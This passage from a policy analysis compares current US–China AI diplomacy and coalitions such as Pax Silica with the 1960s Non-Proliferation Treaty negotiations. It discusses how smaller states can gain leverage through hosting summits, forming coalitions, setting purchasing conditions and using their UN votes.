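The pressure Gruber described may already exist in AI. By the end of June 2026, Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain alliance, had 24 signatories. In July, 29 countries, apparently China and 28 partners, signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Experts at a Brookings discussion that month said that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about access to American frontier models because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Some of these governments may have joined the alliance partly because they feared being left out, though they may also value it for other reasons.

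Rivalry between the two powers reduces this pressure. In June, American export controls on Anthropic's models disrupted foreign companies and governments that relied on them. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* describes Chinese officials and executives taking advantage of this at a UN event in Geneva in July, where they offered ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and elsewhere open models that users can download and run themselves. A government with a second supplier has less to fear from staying out of the American club. It can also deal with both sides or with the UN. El Salvador joined Pax Silica in June and co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue in July.

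Cooperation between the United States and China could weaken smaller states' bargaining position. Joint limits on open models might reduce a real danger, but they would also restrict the models that let other governments refuse American terms. Smaller states would therefore need consultation most once the two powers had begun to agree.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. The disarmament committee that negotiated it in Geneva had seats for eighteen nations and was co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union. According to *The Nonproliferation Treaty* (2009), a journal article on the negotiations, the committee devoted most of its work to the treaty from July 1965 to April 1968.

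The United States and the Soviet Union, as co-chairs, decided the core of the treaty between themselves. Articles I and II forbid nuclear states to transfer nuclear weapons and other states to acquire them. PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I and II of the NPT* (2025), a Russian study, points out that Washington had to negotiate with its allies as well as with Moscow, and so implicitly represented them. The Soviet Union was freer to set its own position. American allies thus had some influence through a separate channel that non-aligned countries lacked.

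On 24 August 1967 the two governments presented a joint draft with eight articles, leaving the rules on inspections blank. The same day, American diplomats abroad received the State Department's *Aide Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty*, which explained the draft and asked for support.

American officials had expected resistance. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) includes a declassified planning paper from April 1967, in which Henry Owen wrote of other countries' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". Japan had no seat on the committee, but it had more influence than some governments that did, because Washington needed its support. William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, flew to Tokyo for consultations. Foreign Minister Takeo Miki asked for assurances that the nuclear powers would eventually disarm,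 and for regular conferences to check whether they had kept their promises.

Mexico proposed its changes in September. Its ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, called the draft "on the whole clearly satisfactory" and did not challenge the two core articles. He asked the nuclear powers to accept obligations in return.

| Subject | What non-nuclear states proposed | What the treaty provides | What followed |
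|---|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Mexico: a duty on nuclear states to negotiate named agreements | A duty on all parties to negotiate in good faith | Large cuts in arsenals, but continuing disputes over the duty |
| Nuclear energy | Mexico: a "duty" to help other countries. Nigeria: a promise to "facilitate" | Nigeria's weaker verb | Export controls on sensitive technology |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Mexico: access to the benefits without discrimination | A separate article on access | Almost no use |
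| Nuclear-free zones | Mexico: a right to create them | The right | Zones in Africa and the South Pacific |
| Reviews | Japan, Romania, Sweden and Italy: regular conferences | Review conferences | A recurring forum for complaints about disarmament |

The article on disarmament shows how far the two powers were willing to go. Mexico wanted each nuclear-weapon state to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on agreements including a test ban and the elimination of stockpiles. American and Soviet negotiators removed the list of agreements and extended the duty to countries without nuclear weapons, so the treaty commits every party to negotiate "in good faith" on "effective measures". Sweden did secure an explicit reference to nuclear disarmament.

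Mexico's request on peaceful nuclear explosions was more detailed. According to *The Mexican Amendments*, a U.S. Mission telegram of September 1967, Mexico wanted international bodies with adequate representation of non-nuclear states to handle requests for help, and it wanted the charge for the devices to be as low as possible. Nuclear explosions for canals or mining never became a normal service. Burr attributes the article's failure mainly to Washington's view that such devices were no different from weapons.

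By early 1968 the draft had eleven articles, and one delegate told the committee that it was longer "to good effect", according to a United Nations record. Other governments had another chance to change it when the two powers took it to the UN General Assembly that spring. American diplomats tried to prevent further Mexican amendments there but only partly succeeded, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*.

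Alberque (2017), in a study for the French institute IFRI, was too generous in concluding that the treaty succeeded because its text met the concerns of the superpowers, their allies and the non-aligned countries. India refused to sign because the treaty left the inequality intact. West Germany hesitated for months, and Australia's prime minister objected to giving up the nuclear option for as long as 25 years. Other states may have decided, as Burr suggests, that a region without nuclear weapons was safer for them.

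By 2018 the American and Russian arsenals were 85 per cent smaller than in the Cold War but still large. Governments had negotiated a test ban, but the US Senate had blocked its ratification. Frustration over slow disarmament helped build support for a separate treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which the UN approved in 2017. Many of the later arguments concern the articles on nuclear energy and disarmament. *Selected key documents from UK state papers*, a collection of British records, finds that the original negotiators gave these articles relatively little attention. The nuclear powers could accept vague duties on those subjects without having to do much immediately.

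Mexico and its partners did better with provisions they could use themselves. African and Pacific governments created nuclear-free zones, and any party could complain at a review conference. Disarmament and access to technology depended on further decisions by the nuclear powers, and those decisions were often slow or restrictive. This suggests that, on AI, smaller states should ask for things such as published test results and advance warnings, which they could use without further permission.

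The treaty also shows a limit of Gruber's argument. The United States and the Soviet Union could not achieve their aim alone, because a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons needs the signatures of countries that might acquire them. This gave Mexico and Japan bargaining power. India could refuse to sign because it found staying outside the treaty tolerable.

The United States and China could limit their own AI developers without the agreement of smaller states such as Mexico. Smaller states would have more leverage if the major powers needed their help, for instance to stop criminals from running dangerous models on computers abroad. The two governments may need such help if they seriously pursue Bessent's aim, quoted in AI Safety in China, of "halting proliferation" to non-state actors.

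### Which governments should agree first?

Supporters of starting with a US–China agreement can point to the two countries' control of the technology. Two governments can also define a technical term more easily than 193 can. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) proposed a regular working group of technical and policy experts from the two countries. This could lead to shared standards for high-risk open models, and perhaps later to red lines for the most advanced ones.

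The experts at the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the US and China cooperated on specific subjects, such as responding to incidents involving open models. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published as Xi's visit to Washington began, advised low expectations because the two governments had different priorities, politics and business models. It still described their talks as a possible foundation for more serious coordination in the years ahead.

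Other governments that wait for the US-China dialogue to produce results may get very little. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the dialogue to remain an exchange of technical practices without negotiation. The Carnegie Endowment also recommends modest goals, which it calls "AI safety in parallel". This is sensible advice for two rivals, but it would leave third countries with no draft to amend, whereas in 1967 the superpowers had to show theirs to other countries.

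The economist Alicia García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, objects that the rest of the world "is not part of the conversation". By "N-2" she means everyone except the United States and China, including Europe, which has a large economy and detailed AI rules. She fears that Washington and Beijing will manage incidents between themselves while each leads its own club, and that Brussels will regulate products it does not make, without the leverage that she says rules need to count as governance.

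Her description of the talks is accurate, but she is less convincing about European rules, because the EU can set conditions for models sold in its own market without American or Chinese consent. But those rules do little about a dangerous model running elsewhere, and a developer can decide not to sell in Europe.

Other governments can also build a coalition without waiting for the major powers. Finland and Norway have done so, and by the time of the Bridgetown summit Macron's call also had the support of 17 states and 10 AI developers, according to Head Topics. If these governments agree on tests and definitions now, Washington and Beijing may later find it convenient to adopt them. But both may instead ignore the coalition or see it as an attempt to constrain them.

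A coalition can also leave some states out. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, urged developing countries to use their existing platforms so that "our concerns do not get deprioritised", Outlook India reported. He also wanted them to share AI tools they had developed themselves. His warning obviously applies to the major powers, but it also applies to the Nordic call, whose first signatories were mostly European. India is not a neutral voice for other developing countries, since it has joined Pax Silica and has its own AI industry to promote.

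If both kinds of talks were held at once, neither would have to wait for the other. One speaker at the Brookings discussion thought the UN could coordinate existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks. The various talks did run at the same time in late 2026, but they had little connection to each other. Washington and Beijing could change this by publishing a draft definition of an AI incident and inviting comments before adopting it. Governments discussing the framework proposed at Bridgetown could then use the same definition.

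Parallel talks strain small governments, which may have only a few officials to follow all of them. They still look like the best choice for smaller states if the major powers share drafts while they can still be changed. Mexico had several months to improve the nuclear treaty, whereas most delegates at the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference had an hour to read the leaders' accord.

### What smaller states can use

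| Means | Instance | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Barbados co-hosted a UN summit and brought up companies' liability for attacks | A host can choose the subjects but cannot oblige anyone to act |
| Coalitions | Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed on an AI roadmap for 2026–2027 | Members have to settle their own differences first |
| Market access | Macron proposed that companies accept safety principles before they can sell | A developer can do without a small market |
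| Conditions of purchase | Mottley wanted a right to switch off systems her government had bought | A contract does not bind attackers or other companies |
| A vote in universal bodies | The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue | The Assembly has no authority over AI developers |

Hosting is the most visible of these means. On the day of the Bridgetown summit, António Guterres praised Barbados for "punching above its weight" (CBC Barbados, *Guterres commends Barbados for punching above its weight globally*). Such praise is expected from a co-host, but Barbados did influence the discussion more than its size would suggest. A country that hosts once still needs another way to keep its subject under discussion afterwards.

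Regional groups could help with that. Barbados, Jamaica and St Vincent and the Grenadines were among those that sent delegations to a ministerial meeting in the Dominican Republic in June 2026, according to EIN Presswire's *Caribbean Voices Shape the Future of Ethical AI at Regional Summit*. The participants adopted the Declaration of Santo Domingo and a roadmap for carrying out the AI ethics principles recommended by UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. Neither document sets rules for frontier models, but the same governments could use the forum to draft a common purchasing contract with Mottley's switch-off clause.

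Smaller states could make more immediate use of their votes in the General Assembly by extending the Global Dialogue. The Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, whereas the scientific panel has a three-year mandate. Smaller states have most of the Assembly's votes, so they could extend the Dialogue even if the United States objected. They could also ask the United States and China to report to the Assembly each year on their bilateral talks, although neither would have to comply.
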